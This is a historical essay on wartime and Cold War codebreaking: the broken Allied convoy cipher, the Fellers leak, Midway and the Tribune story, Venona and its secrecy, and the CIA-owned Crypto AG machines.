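The American codebreakers who read U-boat traffic, known as the Atlantic Section, had often seen German messages that told a group to expect a convoy. These messages did not prove that the Germans were reading the convoy cipher, because U-boat command could have learned of a convoy from agents, aircraft or radio bearings, and the convoys themselves did not keep radio silence. The U-boats also often missed the convoys, because the Allies were using Enigma decrypts to steer convoys around them. The Section took these failures as a sign that German intelligence was poor, so the Allies' success with Enigma hid the German break of the convoy cipher.

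Suspicion grew in February 1943. Another chapter, HyperWar's *Compromise of Naval Ciphers #3 and #5*, describes how U-boat command rearranged three groups within half an hour on the evening of 18 February. It gave up on an eastbound convoy to catch a westbound one, ON 166, and moved one group to cut off any escape to the south just after the Allies had ordered ON 166 south. The Section warned Admiral Ernest King, the commander of the US fleet, on 26 February, but clever guesswork could still explain the German move.

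The proof came in May, after U-boats found convoy HX 237 on a route that should have carried it clear of them. Three of the relevant German messages were in a double encipherment that the navy reserved for officers. The codebreakers got into them by correctly guessing that they opened with a version of the German for "an expected convoy". The first message placed the convoy at 43°57′ north, 48°25′ west at a stated time on 6 May. An escort ship had reported it at 43°56′ north, 48°27′ west at exactly that time. The positions differed slightly because the Germans gave theirs as grid squares, and the middle of the square was slightly off the reported point. U-boat command might have guessed the general area, but it is hard to see how it could have guessed a position to within two miles at a given minute.

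The comparison required both the German messages and the Allied orders that sent convoys on new routes. The Section read the messages but did not receive the orders, and it had even had to fight for daily estimates of where the convoys were. It could find the message that the Germans had read only after it gained access to the convoy files through King's submarine tracking room. The rules that kept secrets within a small circle had protected the Enigma break, but they also delayed the discovery that the Germans had broken the convoy cipher.

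### Why the cipher stayed in use

The Americans proved in mid-May 1943 that Naval Cypher No. 3 had been broken, and No. 5 replaced it on 10 June, which is quick for a system shared by two navies. The longer delay came earlier and was mainly British. The Independent reports that Bletchley Park had discovered the break by 1 November 1942, seven months before the change.

A British list from June 1943, HyperWar's *Confirmed Cases of Allied Cipher Compromise in 1942*, may help to explain this. It has only six cases for No. 3, including reports of a Norwegian freighter's sinking and a submarine's departure from Freetown. The information appeared in German messages two to twenty days after the Allies had sent it. The list does not show when anyone recognised each case. But if this was all the evidence the Admiralty had in late 1942, the break could have looked like a nuisance that gave the Germans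 information too late for them to sink any ships.

According to the American history, nobody acted before May 1943. That seems too strong, because the British added precautions on 15 December 1942 that shut the B-Dienst out until February. A partial repair like this can make a problem look solved. The same history attributes the delay more generally to a "natural reluctance" to order costly and complicated changes without certain proof. New books had to reach every ship and station that used the cipher, and a ship without them could not read its orders. Anglo-American communications had also become so tangled that no one seemed to know how often a message went out, or in which systems.

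Even after the proof, the British first proposed to keep No. 3 through June and change its tables weekly. More evidence overcame this proposal. The Section counted 22 confirmed or presumed cases in May and the first ten days of June. In some of them, U-boat command gave its captains the names and patrol positions of American submarines.

By then the B-Dienst was doing its best work, but the U-boats were losing anyway. Allied aircraft could drive them off or sink them even when the U-boats knew where a convoy would be. In late May a group of U-boats used a decrypt to find convoy HX 239, and the Allies sank at least six of them. The American historians thought desperation had made U-boat command careless with its source, so that it passed on everything it had in messages the Allies could read. They judged that the U-boat commander was "sacrificing his best source of intelligence" when his fleet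 could no longer benefit from it.

By September 1943 the Atlantic Section suspected that the Germans were reading the new cipher, No. 5, as well, although the Naval Historical Society of Australia says that the change finally made British signals secure. The British were unconvinced and replied that the Germans could have pieced together the general pattern of convoys from minor sources. The Section then matched German messages to Allied ones in October and November, but found no more cases after that.

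### The American attaché in Cairo

Colonel Bonner Fellers, the US military attaché in Cairo, was unknowingly the German army's best source in North Africa. British officers told him almost everything, and he radioed long reports on their plans, losses and mistakes to Washington in the Military Intelligence Code, often called the Black Code.

In the autumn of 1941, shortly before the United States entered the war, Italian counterintelligence stole the code that the American attaché in Cairo used. A section that specialised in burgling embassies opened the safe of the attaché at the American embassy in Rome, photographed the codebook and put it back exactly where it had been. New Lines Magazine's *The Espionage That Won — and Almost Lost — the War at El Alamein* (2022) bases this account on what four former members of the section told British intelligence in 1944. Because the book was still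 in the safe, the Americans had no reason to replace it. The Italians could read the Cairo messages within weeks and had shared the code with Germany by January 1942.

The German cryptanalyst Flicke writes instead, in *The Lost Keys to El Alamein*, that the Germans had solved the code themselves by July 1941 and that General Erwin Rommel benefited from it that November. The CIA journal that published his account added a note that the theft had left the cryptanalysts only the extra layer of encipherment to work out, and that Flicke habitually exaggerates what intercepts achieved. According to HistoryNet, the Germans had access for six months and 11 days. If that access ended when Flicke says it did, it would have begun in December 1941.

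According to Flicke, Fellers's office would send a message at about eight in the morning, a cryptanalyst in Berlin would receive it by nine and decrypt it by ten, and Rommel would have it before noon. In June 1942, Fellers reported that British commandos would attack nine airfields on the night of the 12th. The Germans were waiting for them, and most of the raids failed. At one airfield in Libya, the Germans killed or captured an entire squad.

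The reports also encouraged Rommel's biggest gamble. He took Tobruk on 21 June with orders to stop at the Egyptian border. Fellers then cabled Washington that the British were in disarray and that this was a good time for Rommel to try to take the Nile Delta. Rommel may have known the gist of the cable before President Roosevelt did. He had 44 tanks left, but he got permission to go on and drove into Egypt on 23 June.

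### How Bletchley Park traced the leak

From late April 1942, Bletchley Park was decrypting Enigma messages that cited a "good source" or a "particularly reliable source" on British plans. Margaret Storey, an analyst who looked for signs that the enemy was reading British codes, thought the most likely explanation was a German agent at headquarters in Cairo. German investigators kept making the same mistake about their own leaks, but Storey was more careful and left the question open.

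On 10 June a new decrypt quoted the source as calling the training of some British units he had visited "inferior according to American ideas." Only an American was likely to put it like that, so Bletchley Park asked Washington whether an American code had been broken. William Friedman, the US Army's chief cryptologist, recognised one of the quoted reports as a message from the attaché's office in Cairo. But he wrongly believed the office had since changed its code, and said enemy agents were probably to blame. The British then sent him the decrypt about the commando raids, which was almost a direct translation of a message from Fellers, and the head of British intelligence threatened to have Churchill cable Roosevelt. Washington confirmed the break by 16 June.

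The order to change the code was ready the next day, but the army sent its radiograms through a commercial company, RCA, which mislaid this one and delayed it by a week. In that week Tobruk fell and Rommel decided to invade Egypt. He lost the source on 24 or early on 25 June, so he advanced on El Alamein without it and ran into a South African division he did not know was there.

Neither the Germans nor the Italians seem to have understood why they lost the source. Flicke blamed German radio. He says it broadcast a play on 27 June about an American attaché in Cairo and his indiscreet reports, and that the messages stopped 36 hours later. The play may well have gone out, but Washington had written its order ten days before that date. The head of Italian military intelligence noticed that the messages contained less about the British from 25 June, and apparently thought the British were telling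 Fellers less. A holder that loses a source can be as mistaken about the reason as a target that suffers a leak. The mistake was lucky for the Allies in this case, because the true explanation would have led the Germans to the break in Enigma.

The source's value is less certain. New Lines Magazine treats it as a main reason for both Rommel's advance and his defeat. The CIA journal's note attributes his failure mainly to the German high command, which would not give him enough tanks and guns. He was certainly short of both, and of fuel, but the stolen reports help explain why he took the risk with so little.

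### Midway's water supply

Japan's navy sent most of its important messages in a code that the Americans called JN-25, which worked much like the convoy cipher. *The Battles for Midway and the Aleutians*, an official American history on ibiblio, dates the break to 13 March 1942. The break was far from complete. In May, Admiral Chester Nimitz, commander of the Pacific Fleet, told Washington that the Americans intercepted about 60 per cent of the messages they could have and decoded 40 per cent of those, or roughly a quarter in all.

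That month the decrypts showed that a large force would attack a place the Japanese called AF. Codebreakers in Hawaii and Australia were sure AF was Midway, a small American base northwest of Hawaii. Some of their colleagues in Washington thought it might be Samoa, Hawaii or even the American west coast.

According to the well-known story, the codebreakers in Hawaii tested whether AF meant Midway. They sent a message to the base by undersea cable, which Japan could not intercept, telling it to radio a plain-language complaint that it was short of water. On 22 May the station in Australia circulated a decrypted message in which Japanese naval intelligence reported that AF had only enough water for two weeks. The test carried almost no risk, because a Japanese officer who read the complaint would see an ordinary supply problem, and only someone who already suspected the code had been broken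 would wonder why the base had not encrypted it.

The official history adds that there is no direct evidence that the ruse took place. But the Japanese message about the water is on record, and it settled the argument, whether or not anyone had deliberately prompted it. Nimitz placed three aircraft carriers where they could surprise the attackers, and on 4 June his aircraft fatally damaged all four Japanese carriers in the striking force.

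### The story in the *Chicago Tribune*

On 7 June the *Chicago Tribune* reported that the navy had known of the Japanese plan in advance. It named the Japanese ships and described how they were organised. Prados (2017), who published the records of the case after a court unsealed them, shows that the newspaper's details, including their mistakes, came from a secret message that Nimitz had sent on 31 May.

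The reporter, Stanley Johnston, had survived the sinking of the carrier *Lexington* in May and was travelling home on a transport, the *Barnett*. The *Barnett*'s radio staff did not normally decode messages addressed to other commands, but they began to do so with officers from the *Lexington* helping there. Johnston first said he had overheard officers talking about the Japanese ships, then said later the same day that he had found a list of them on a table. His editor in Chicago added the claim that the information came from naval intelligence and put a Washington dateline on the story.

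The article did not mention codes, but on 5 July the gossip columnist Walter Winchell told his radio audience that intercepted messages had twice changed the fate of the world. Two days later he wrote that the *Tribune* had allegedly revealed how the navy decoded Japanese messages. Winchell's claims worried the codebreakers far more than the original story had (U.S. Naval Institute, 2007).

Roosevelt and his navy secretary, Frank Knox, wanted to prosecute. William Mitchell, the lawyer in charge, kept raising objections. The Espionage Act required proof of intent to harm the country, and its wording dealt with handing over documents. The wartime censorship code did not forbid newspapers to name enemy ships, and nobody had made Johnston sign the usual promise to submit his work for review. Mitchell also warned that a trial would expose the codebreaking and keep the leak in the news, where Japan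 might notice it if it had not already.

The government went ahead anyway and announced a grand jury on 7 August, this time over the newspaper's failure to submit the story for censorship. Time's *Navy v. Tribune* observed at the time that the government had not said which secret the paper had given away. The jurors did not find out either. Naval codebreakers were due to explain the harm to them, but Admiral King refused to let them testify, and the jury indicted nobody. (The official history says that a grand jury returned indictments on 7 July. The unsealed records show no such thing.)

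King probably made the right choice, because a conviction would have required the navy to confirm in court what the newspaper had only implied. But any attentive reader could already tell from the public announcement of a grand jury that the article contained something important.

### Whether Japan noticed

Japan changed its main naval code on 15 August, only two months after an earlier change, and altered nearly all its other codes as well. The Americans needed almost four months to regain access. The codebreakers at Pearl Harbor thought the article had done the damage, and their colleagues in Washington were certain that the article and the publicity around it had caused the changes.

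The timing is weak evidence. Japan changed parts of JN-25 every few months throughout the war. A new version introduced at the end of May, before the article appeared, had already made almost all new messages unreadable. The August change came ten weeks after the article but just eight days after American marines landed on Guadalcanal, where the Japanese had reason to fear that any codebooks they left behind would be captured.

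Japan's continued use of JN-25 is more telling. The historian Elliot Carlson, whose lawsuit opened the jury records, argues that a navy that knew its code was broken would have replaced it with a completely different system. *1942 Tribune story implied Americans cracked Japanese code* (Rosenberg-Douglas, 2017) reports his conclusion that Japan's naval leaders never realised the code was broken and kept using versions of it until the end of the war. That fits the evidence better than the codebreakers' view, though somebody in Tokyo could still have read the story and asked for a routine change to come early. The official history leaves the question open.

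It is also unclear whether anyone in Tokyo saw the article in time, or at all. The FBI investigated what Japanese diplomats and businessmen held in the United States could have read before they sailed for home on 18 June, and found that their access to newspapers had been very limited. Even if Japanese officials did see the article, they might have explained it away, as German officials did with clear reports that Enigma was broken. A newspaper can be wrong, or can print a false story to mislead an enemy. The Atlantic Section and Bletchley Park found their own side's information in the enemy's messages, correct to the minute or nearly word for word. That evidence was much harder to dismiss, but they still took months to persuade everyone.

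### Killing Yamamoto

In April 1943 the United States risked exposing its break of JN-25 to kill Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, the commander of Japan's Combined Fleet, who had planned the attack on Pearl Harbor. A decrypt gave the timetable for his tour of forward bases. On 18 April American fighters flew hundreds of miles from Guadalcanal, met his aircraft near Bougainville and shot it down.

In the Mediterranean, the British normally let the enemy see a reconnaissance aircraft before an attack. The Americans couldn't do that here, because Yamamoto would have turned back if his party had seen one. The arrival of fighters so far from their base, at the right minute, strongly suggested that somebody had read his timetable. The Americans spread a story that coastwatchers, Allied observers hidden on Japanese-held islands, had reported his departure, and they said nothing about his death until Japan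 announced it in May.

Japan kept the code, so the gamble succeeded, but that does not show it was a good one. The Americans were still relying on JN-25 to follow the Japanese fleet, and they could not have known how Japan would react. They judged that killing Yamamoto was worth the risk because Japan had nobody of the same ability to replace him.

### Marshall's letter and the Purple decrypts

Japan's diplomats used a cipher machine that the Americans called Purple. US Army codebreakers began reading its messages in 1940, and the messages also became a source of intelligence on Germany when the Japanese ambassador in Berlin began to report what Hitler and his generals told him. In September 1944 General Marshall learned that Thomas Dewey, the Republican candidate for president, knew about the break. Dewey could have used it in the campaign to argue that Roosevelt had been warned of Pearl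 Harbor.

Marshall wrote to Dewey and had an officer deliver the letter by hand. Dewey stopped after the opening lines, because reading on would have bound him to silence about things he already knew. Marshall sent a second version with easier terms, and Dewey read it. In it, Marshall said that the ambassador's messages were the main source on Hitler's intentions in Europe, that Japan was still using the codes concerned, and that the victories of the Coral Sea and Midway had depended on decrypts. He also gave an example of how easily such a source could be lost. American agents had secretly searched the Japanese embassy in Portugal without telling the codebreakers. Japan changed its military attachés' code worldwide, and more than a year later the Americans still could not read the new one.

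Dewey did not raise the matter, and lost the election. By staying silent, he gave up a good argument against Roosevelt, who had been reading Japanese diplomatic messages before the attack on Pearl Harbor. Marshall could protect the break only by telling Dewey more about it, even though Dewey had a strong reason to use the information in his campaign.

The secret lasted another year. Congress opened hearings on Pearl Harbor in November 1945, after Japan's surrender. The Purple decrypts were central evidence of what Washington had known, and they became public about five years after the break. Marshall's letter to Dewey came out in the same hearings that December, and readers could learn from it how Nimitz had known about Midway.

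When Samuel Eliot Morison, the navy's historian, published his account of Midway in 1949, he still could not mention the codebreaking. He credited Nimitz's foreknowledge to "various bits of information from a variety of sources". An assistant who knew about the codebreaking had to keep quiet while Morison worked, and later arranged for officials to tell him on condition that he did not print it. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the public began to learn of the codebreakers' part only in 1967, from Walter Lord's book *Incredible Victory*. That date is more than twenty years too late if a letter in the record of a congressional hearing counts as public disclosure, and twenty-five years too late if Winchell's remarks do.

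## Soviet messages: the disclosure of 1927 and the Venona decrypts

Governments have rarely revealed a code break on purpose. Britain did so on 24 May 1927, when the prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, read decrypted Soviet telegrams to the House of Commons to justify breaking off relations with Moscow. The Soviet Union then moved its diplomatic messages to one-time pads, which Britain could not break. American codebreakers decrypted some of these messages in the 1940s, but only because the Soviet office that produced the pads had issued some pages twice. Moscow soon learned of the American break from its spies, but the United States kept it officially secret until 1995.

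### Telegrams read aloud in Parliament

Twelve days before Baldwin spoke, police had raided the London building that the Soviet Trade Delegation shared with Arcos, a Soviet trading company. Instead of the confidential government document they were looking for, they found letters to Communist groups and a list of secret addresses for writing to Communist parties abroad. But Baldwin had no arrests to report, and in Hansard (1927), the record of parliamentary debates, an opposition leader remarks that even Baldwin's own side had laughed at the more lurid passages of his statement.

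The telegrams made a stronger case. Soviet diplomats had insisted that Mikhail Borodin, an adviser to the Chinese Nationalists, had nothing to do with their government. Baldwin quoted a telegram of November 1926 in which Moscow told its representative in Peking that Borodin was to "take his orders direct from Moscow". In another, from April 1927, the Soviet chargé d'affaires in London, Arkady Rosengolz, asked for material to use in a campaign against British policy in China. Two weeks later Rosengolz wired that he doubted the British would raid his embassy, but suggested not sending sensitive papers by post for a while.

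Baldwin did not say how the government had obtained the telegrams, only that they had come into its possession. A spy could have stolen them, but while reading one out, Baldwin told the House that a word was missing. A stolen copy would have had the word, so the gap pointed to codebreaking. David Lloyd George, a former prime minister, then asked him to print the documents in full with their headings, and the government published a collection soon afterwards. In 1917, by contrast, Britain had held back the Zimmermann telegram until it had a copy that seemed to come from Mexico.

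Rosengolz denied that his embassy had sent or received any such telegrams, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past. The denial may have helped him in public, but officials in Moscow could compare the published telegrams with their own files.

The government got the break in relations that it wanted, which lasted until 1929, but the codebreakers' loss lasted much longer. The University of Warwick's *The ARCOS raid and the break in Anglo-Soviet relations, 1927*, a guide to archive documents, calls the publication counter-productive because the Soviets changed their encryption. Ministers may have expected the damage to be temporary, because British governments had published intercepted Soviet telegrams in 1920 and 1923 and the codebreakers had recovered from the cipher changes that followed. This time the Soviets switched to one-time pads, and the codebreakers could not recover.

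A formerly top-secret history by NSA (1995) gives some idea of what Britain lost. An American officer who visited the British diplomatic codebreakers in 1943 reported that they had studied Soviet diplomatic messages before 1941, concluded that these used one-time pads, and given up. They had done better with other Soviet systems, reading messages between Moscow and foreign Communist parties from 1930 to 1937. But Soviet spies abroad sent their reports as diplomatic telegrams, so Britain could not read those either. John Tiltman, a senior British codebreaker, later recalled that they threw away a room full of unsorted Soviet messages because nobody could read them, and "regretted it afterward."

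### Why a one-time pad works, and how it fails

A Soviet clerk disguised codebook groups by adding digits to them, much as users of the Allied convoy cipher did. He took the digits from the next unused part of a pad of random numbers, whereas the convoy cipher's clerks reused the same table. The receiver had an identical pad and subtracted the digits.

Suppose the codebook gives 2871 for "meeting" and the next digits on the pad are 9045. The clerk adds them one digit at a time without carrying, so that 2 plus 9 gives 1, and sends 1816. Someone who intercepts 1816 and has the codebook, but not the pad, can try every possible pad number. Subtracting 9045 without borrowing gives 2871, or "meeting", but subtracting 6596 gives 5320, which might mean "airfield", and every other word in the book also has a pad number that produces it. The pad is random, so all these numbers are equally likely, and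 the intercepted digits give no reason to prefer one word to another, however fast the interceptor's computer is.

This protection disappears if a clerk uses the same pad digits again. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the code groups in two messages and *k* is the pad number added to both, subtracting one encrypted group from the other gives

(*p*₁ + *k*) − (*p*₂ + *k*) = *p*₁ − *p*₂

and the pad number cancels out. The codebreaker now has the difference between two pieces of meaningful text. If he correctly guesses a stock phrase in one message, he gets the matching code groups in the other, and he can check whether they make sense there. He must still work out what the groups mean, which is very hard if he has never seen the codebook.

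The clerks did not know they were reusing pad pages. NSA explains that the Soviet producers had duplicated some pads and sent the copies to different users. The usual explanation is that they could not keep up with wartime demand. The same page might encrypt both a spy's report from New York and a telegram from Washington about American supplies for the Red Army. The supply messages were numerous and predictably worded, so they gave codebreakers good material for guessing.

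### Venona, 1943 to 1980

The American army began work on Soviet diplomatic messages on 1 February 1943 at Arlington Hall, its codebreaking headquarters in Virginia. The project, which got the codename Venona much later, started with two people, a lieutenant and Gene Grabeel, who had been a schoolteacher until a few weeks earlier. The army hid the project from the British, although their liaison officer had a desk in the same room.

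In October 1943 Richard Hallock, an archaeologist serving in the military, used punched-card machines to compare the beginnings and ends of 10,000 Soviet trade messages. He found pairs that had been enciphered with the same pad pages. His sample happened to come mostly from 1942 and early 1943. According to NSA, the same test on messages from the following year would have found nothing.

Codebreakers broke into the messages of the Soviet intelligence service, later called the KGB, in November 1944. On 1 May, the service had changed how its clerks showed which pad page they were using, which made duplicate pages easier to find. Cecil Phillips, one of the codebreakers, ranked this change second only to the duplicate pads among the things the KGB did that helped them succeed.

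The KGB may have made the change because of a warning. Elizabeth Bentley, a courier for Soviet spies who later went to the FBI, said that in the spring of 1944 Lauchlin Currie, an economist at the White House, had let her network know that the Americans were about to break the Soviet code. Currie denied it, though another official remembered him admitting it. NSA finds the timing suspicious but leaves the question open. If the warning did prompt the change, the KGB made its messages easier to read by acting promptly on accurate information.

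Nobody at Arlington Hall yet knew that these were spies' messages. In 1946 the linguist Meredith Gardner began to reconstruct the KGB's codebook, which he had never seen. That summer he recovered a phrase from a message of August 1944, and on 20 December he read a message that the KGB's New York office had sent to Moscow two years before, listing leading scientists on the American atomic bomb project. In 1947 he found that someone on the War Department's general staff had been passing secrets. The army told the FBI, and the FBI agent Robert Lamphere worked closely with Gardner from October 1948.

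The codebreakers eventually translated about 3,000 messages, many only in part. NSA's *Venona Story* (2019), a short public history, shows how much their success depended on the supply of duplicate pages. The codebreakers could read 1.8 per cent of the KGB's messages from New York to Moscow for 1942, 15 per cent for 1943 and 49 per cent for 1944, but only 1.5 per cent of the messages from its Washington office for 1945.

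The messages referred to agents by covernames, which the FBI matched to people by comparing details such as journeys and jobs. In August 1949 it identified Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the bomb, and in June 1950 Julius Rosenberg, who ran a group of spies in New York. The decrypts also exposed or confirmed other agents, including the physicist Theodore Hall, the Justice Department employee Judith Coplon and the British diplomat Donald Maclean. By mid-1952 about 65 Americans working for the KGB had been identified. The messages mention several hundred Soviet agents or contacts in the United States, many of whom remain unidentified. A covername did not prove guilt, since the KGB also gave covernames to people it merely wrote about, such as President Roosevelt, whom it called KAPITAN.

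Britain lost the U-boats' messages when the Germans added a fourth wheel to Enigma, but the Soviets could do nothing to protect the messages decrypted in Venona, because the Americans had already collected them. The Soviets had used almost all the duplicate pages before Gardner read his first text, so by the usual measure the break had hardly any useful life. But it produced new identifications for decades, because a spy who had reported in 1944 might still be in his job in 1950.

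Analysts also continued to find new material. In 1953 an NSA cryptanalyst broke into an earlier KGB codebook. His colleagues realised only then that a half-burned codebook an American team had brought back from Germany in 1945 was a copy of it. NSA closed the programme on 1 October 1980, after the FBI and other customers had spent years hoping to identify the remaining covernames.

### How Moscow found out

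William Weisband, a Russian-speaking officer who had reportedly worked for the KGB since 1934, joined the Russian section at Arlington Hall around the beginning of 1945. He was one of the section's best linguists, and colleagues brought him difficult passages. They remembered him as friendly and rather idle, and said he wandered about, gave parties and sold jewellery. He asked the section's secretary to show him anything interesting that crossed her desk, and he looked over Gardner's shoulder while Gardner worked on the list of atomic scientists, the first important result of the break.

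Venona helped to expose Weisband. The decrypts led the FBI to a KGB courier, who named Jones York, an aircraft engineer. In April 1950 York told the FBI about an earlier contact, "Bill", who had identified himself in 1941 with the other half of a torn photograph of Shirley Temple. York identified Bill as Weisband.

By then Kim Philby had taken over as a source. Philby, a Soviet agent in Britain's Secret Intelligence Service, came to Washington in October 1949 as its liaison officer and received Venona translations as part of his job. He could therefore follow the search for HOMER, the agent who had passed British telegrams to the KGB in 1944 and 1945. In the spring of 1951, when investigators were close to identifying Maclean as HOMER, Philby had him warned. Maclean fled in late May with Guy Burgess, another Soviet agent. The flight drew suspicion to Philby, and London recalled him.

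The decrypts also contained evidence about Philby, under the covername STANLEY. In September 1945, Moscow confirmed to its London office that STANLEY's information about events in Canada was correct. A Soviet cipher clerk had just defected there, and Philby was one of the few people in London who knew. But the codebreakers had hardly any other messages to compare with this one. A British radio unit had happened to record the London traffic for part of that month, and the codebreakers could read about 25 messages from Moscow, mostly in fragments. Britain had not kept most of the earlier traffic because it believed one-time pads made it worthless.

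Someone later told Tiltman that the whole future of the world would have been different if he had not thrown the messages away. That is surely too strong, since only messages on duplicated pages would have been readable. But some of the discarded messages might have been among these, and Philby might then have come under suspicion earlier, so Baldwin's speech may still have been harming Britain twenty years later.

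### Black Friday

Weisband probably did his greatest damage outside Venona. After the war, American and British codebreakers had broken into several systems that the Soviet armed forces and police were still using, but during 1948 they lost access to every major one. The Americans could not read high-level Soviet messages for many years afterward, including when the Korean War began in June 1950. NSA considers Weisband, who had seen work on all the lost systems, the probable source of the loss.

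Codebreakers called the loss Black Friday, usually dated to 29 October 1948. NSA's 1995 history gives the date as 20 December 1949, a Tuesday, and calls the event a myth as far as Venona is concerned. The changes of 1948 were real, but they probably took longer than a day. In August of that year the Soviets ordered their forces to send enciphered messages by landline wherever possible, which kept them off the radio. The US Navy finished a study of the changes three days before the usual date for Black Friday.

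That study found no clear evidence of a leak and concluded that the Soviets had taken reasonable precautions. The army's codebreakers officially agreed, although some of them suspected a spy. In 1950, two leaders of the American codebreaking agencies told the FBI that they had feared a leak because the Soviets changed their domestic systems every time Arlington Hall broke into them. The innocent explanation was plausible, since competent security services do improve their ciphers from time to time, but routine improvements were unlikely to follow the breaks so closely. Even now, nobody can prove that Weisband caused each change.

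### Secret from the public after Moscow knew

The government never tried Weisband for espionage. He failed to obey a grand jury's orders in 1950 and served a year in jail for contempt of court. Oliver Kirby, who ran the Russian section, told NSA's historian that his agency was content to see Weisband go quietly to jail, and listed the possible consequences of an open trial. NSA blacked out that list before releasing the history.

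In the other cases too, the FBI could not show a decrypt to a jury, so it needed a confession or independent evidence. Fuchs confessed, but Hall did not, and the government never charged him, although one of the messages gave his real name. Julius Rosenberg and his wife Ethel were executed in 1953 after a trial in which the main witness was her brother, who had been a spy himself. According to one message, Ethel knew about her husband's work but, because of poor health, did not work herself. Secrecy also kept this message from her lawyers, who could have argued that it cleared her of spying.

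Alan Belmont, a senior FBI official, explained in a 1956 memorandum why the bureau was reluctant to use the decrypts in court. A judge might exclude them as hearsay. Their gaps and covernames left much of their meaning open to dispute, and defence lawyers could demand to question the codebreakers. A trial would also show Moscow how much the Americans had read.

These were serious reasons in the 1950s. Moscow knew about the programme, but after Philby left Washington in June 1951 it probably could not tell which messages the codebreakers had solved since, or which agents they would identify next. But the secrecy hindered the people hunting the spies. When the FBI investigated Currie's alleged warning in 1953 and 1954, NSA first told the FBI that nobody had broken a Russian code in 1942 or 1943, then sent it looking for a naval officer who had supposedly carried decrypts to Roosevelt. NSA's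 historian calls that lead "preposterous". NSA's security office did not learn of York's evidence against Weisband until 1960, ten years after York gave it to the FBI.

Meanwhile the public argued about Soviet espionage without the best evidence. In 1953 the attorney general accused Harry Dexter White, a former Treasury official who had since died, of having been a Soviet spy, and said President Truman had ignored warnings about him. Truman objected, but neither side could cite the decrypts, in which White appears prominently. Bentley's critics called her a fantasist, although the decrypts confirmed much of what she said. In Britain an MP asked in October 1955 about Philby's "dubious third man activities", and the foreign secretary replied that he had no reason to think Philby a traitor, but Philby fled to Moscow in 1963.

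Congress later set up a commission on government secrecy, led by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan. Its 1997 report used Venona as a leading example, arguing that the government had hidden from its own citizens something the Soviet Union already knew and had left them to quarrel for decades about who had been a spy. Moynihan also believed that the army had never told Truman about the decrypts, but this is hard to confirm or rule out.

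The criticism is largely right, though earlier disclosure would not have settled every dispute, including the one over who was behind the covername ALES. In 1950 Lamphere thought ALES might be Alger Hiss, a former State Department official whom a jury had convicted of perjury that January for denying that he had passed on secret documents. By 1995 NSA's historian was certain that he was, but Hiss's defenders still dispute the identification after reading the message.

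The case for silence was weakest after 1980, when there was no longer any work to protect. NSA could still point to the privacy of people named in the messages, some of whom had done nothing wrong, and it withheld some names when it finally published. But when Robert Louis Benson of its security office proposed to write a history of Venona in about 1981, the official in charge said the subject was too sensitive. Benson got permission ten years later. The foreword to his history, dated March 1995, still referred to a "necessarily limited readership" within the intelligence agencies. That July the director of the CIA released the first translations at a public ceremony, according to Benson and Warner's *Venona* (1996). By then Moscow had known about the work for about fifty years. Some details of the work remain secret, and Coldspur's *Inkblots and Bullet Holes*, a study by an independent researcher,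 criticizes the British and American agencies for still refusing to explain fully how they read the messages.

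## Crypto AG: rigged machines sold for decades

Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to governments around the world in the second half of the twentieth century. From 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly owned it and had it sell many customers machines whose messages the NSA could read. Some customers found weaknesses, a salesman accused the company on television, and an American newspaper printed much of the story in 1995. The CIA nevertheless kept the business going until 2018, and the public learned who had owned it only in February 2020.

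### From a friendship to a purchase

Crypto AG's founder, the Swedish inventor Boris Hagelin, made his fortune from a small cipher machine that the US Army used in the Second World War. He was a friend of William Friedman, the army cryptologist who had helped trace the Cairo leak. Most countries used Hagelin's equipment after the war, and the Americans could read the messages it encrypted. Around 1950 Hagelin was developing a much better machine, the CX-52, and Friedman warned his superiors that they would lose this ability within a few years.

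Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, whose authors advised the journalists who exposed Crypto AG's secret ownership, describes Friedman's remedy. Hagelin would sell only machines whose messages the Americans could read, the CIA would control sales of the CX-52, and he would receive $700,000. American officials turned this down twice because they did not trust Hagelin. He still acted as if they had accepted, keeping them informed about his customers and sending Friedman a nearly finished CX-52 in 1952.

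It is unclear when this became a real agreement. Journalists dated it to a meeting in Washington in 1951. The National Security Archive (2020), a research institute that has published many of Friedman's papers, points to an offer he made in Switzerland in February 1955, which Hagelin promptly accepted. By 1957 Hagelin was planning new machines with different levels of security for countries that leaned toward the West, for friendly neutrals such as Finland, and for countries of "doubtful orientation", such as India and Egypt. Secret marks on the instruction manuals would show which group each was for.

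The CIA put the arrangement in writing in November 1960. Hagelin could sell anything to NATO countries, Sweden and Switzerland, and a chart limited what everyone else could buy. At first this mainly kept good machines away from certain countries. Then electronics began to replace wheels. Crypto AG's engineers knew little about electronics, so NSA designed the part of the new machines that encrypted messages.

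In 1967 French and German intelligence offered to buy the company from Hagelin, who was then 74. The Americans eventually joined the Germans and shut out the French. On 4 June 1970 the BND bought Crypto AG for 25 million Swiss francs, about $7 million, and eight days later it gave the CIA half the shares. The Liechtenstein lawyers who fronted for the owner did not know that either agency was involved. Siemens, the German engineering company, advised Crypto AG on its products and agreed to pose as the owner if anyone asked.

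### A machine that looks sound

A machine of this kind uses the key to produce a long stream of random-looking digits and combines them with the message, much as a Soviet clerk combined code groups with digits from his pad. Unlike the pad's digits, the machine's digits come from a rule. A buyer can check that the machine correctly deciphers what it has enciphered, that the stream passes statistical tests, and that there are far too many keys to try one by one. But these checks can't rule out a regularity in the rule that makes breaking the cipher feasible, though laborious, and the designer may know of one.

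NSA's Peter Jenks first tried this on the CX-52. Users could set up the original machine so that its stream soon repeated, which made the encryption easy to break. Jenks made the cycle longer, which customers could confirm, but he also made the wheels move in a pattern he knew how to attack. Crypto AG advertised the new version as more secure and received many orders. Hagelin knew about the weakness but didn't disclose it. Jenks then applied the same idea to electronic machines.

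A magazine article in 1998 claimed that Crypto AG's devices sent out the secret key along with each message. According to Crypto Museum, only one device, which encrypted speech, did this. With the others, the NSA still needed a good deal of computing power to recover a message.

### What the owners read

Most of what is known about the scale of the operation comes from *MINERVA*, a CIA history written after 2000, and from German documents that reached journalists with it. The Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation, the Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services, also got a copy of the history. In *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), the committee judged it authentic but found mistakes in what it says about Switzerland. The figures come from Crypto AG's owners, and the CIA was proud of the operation, so they may be too high.

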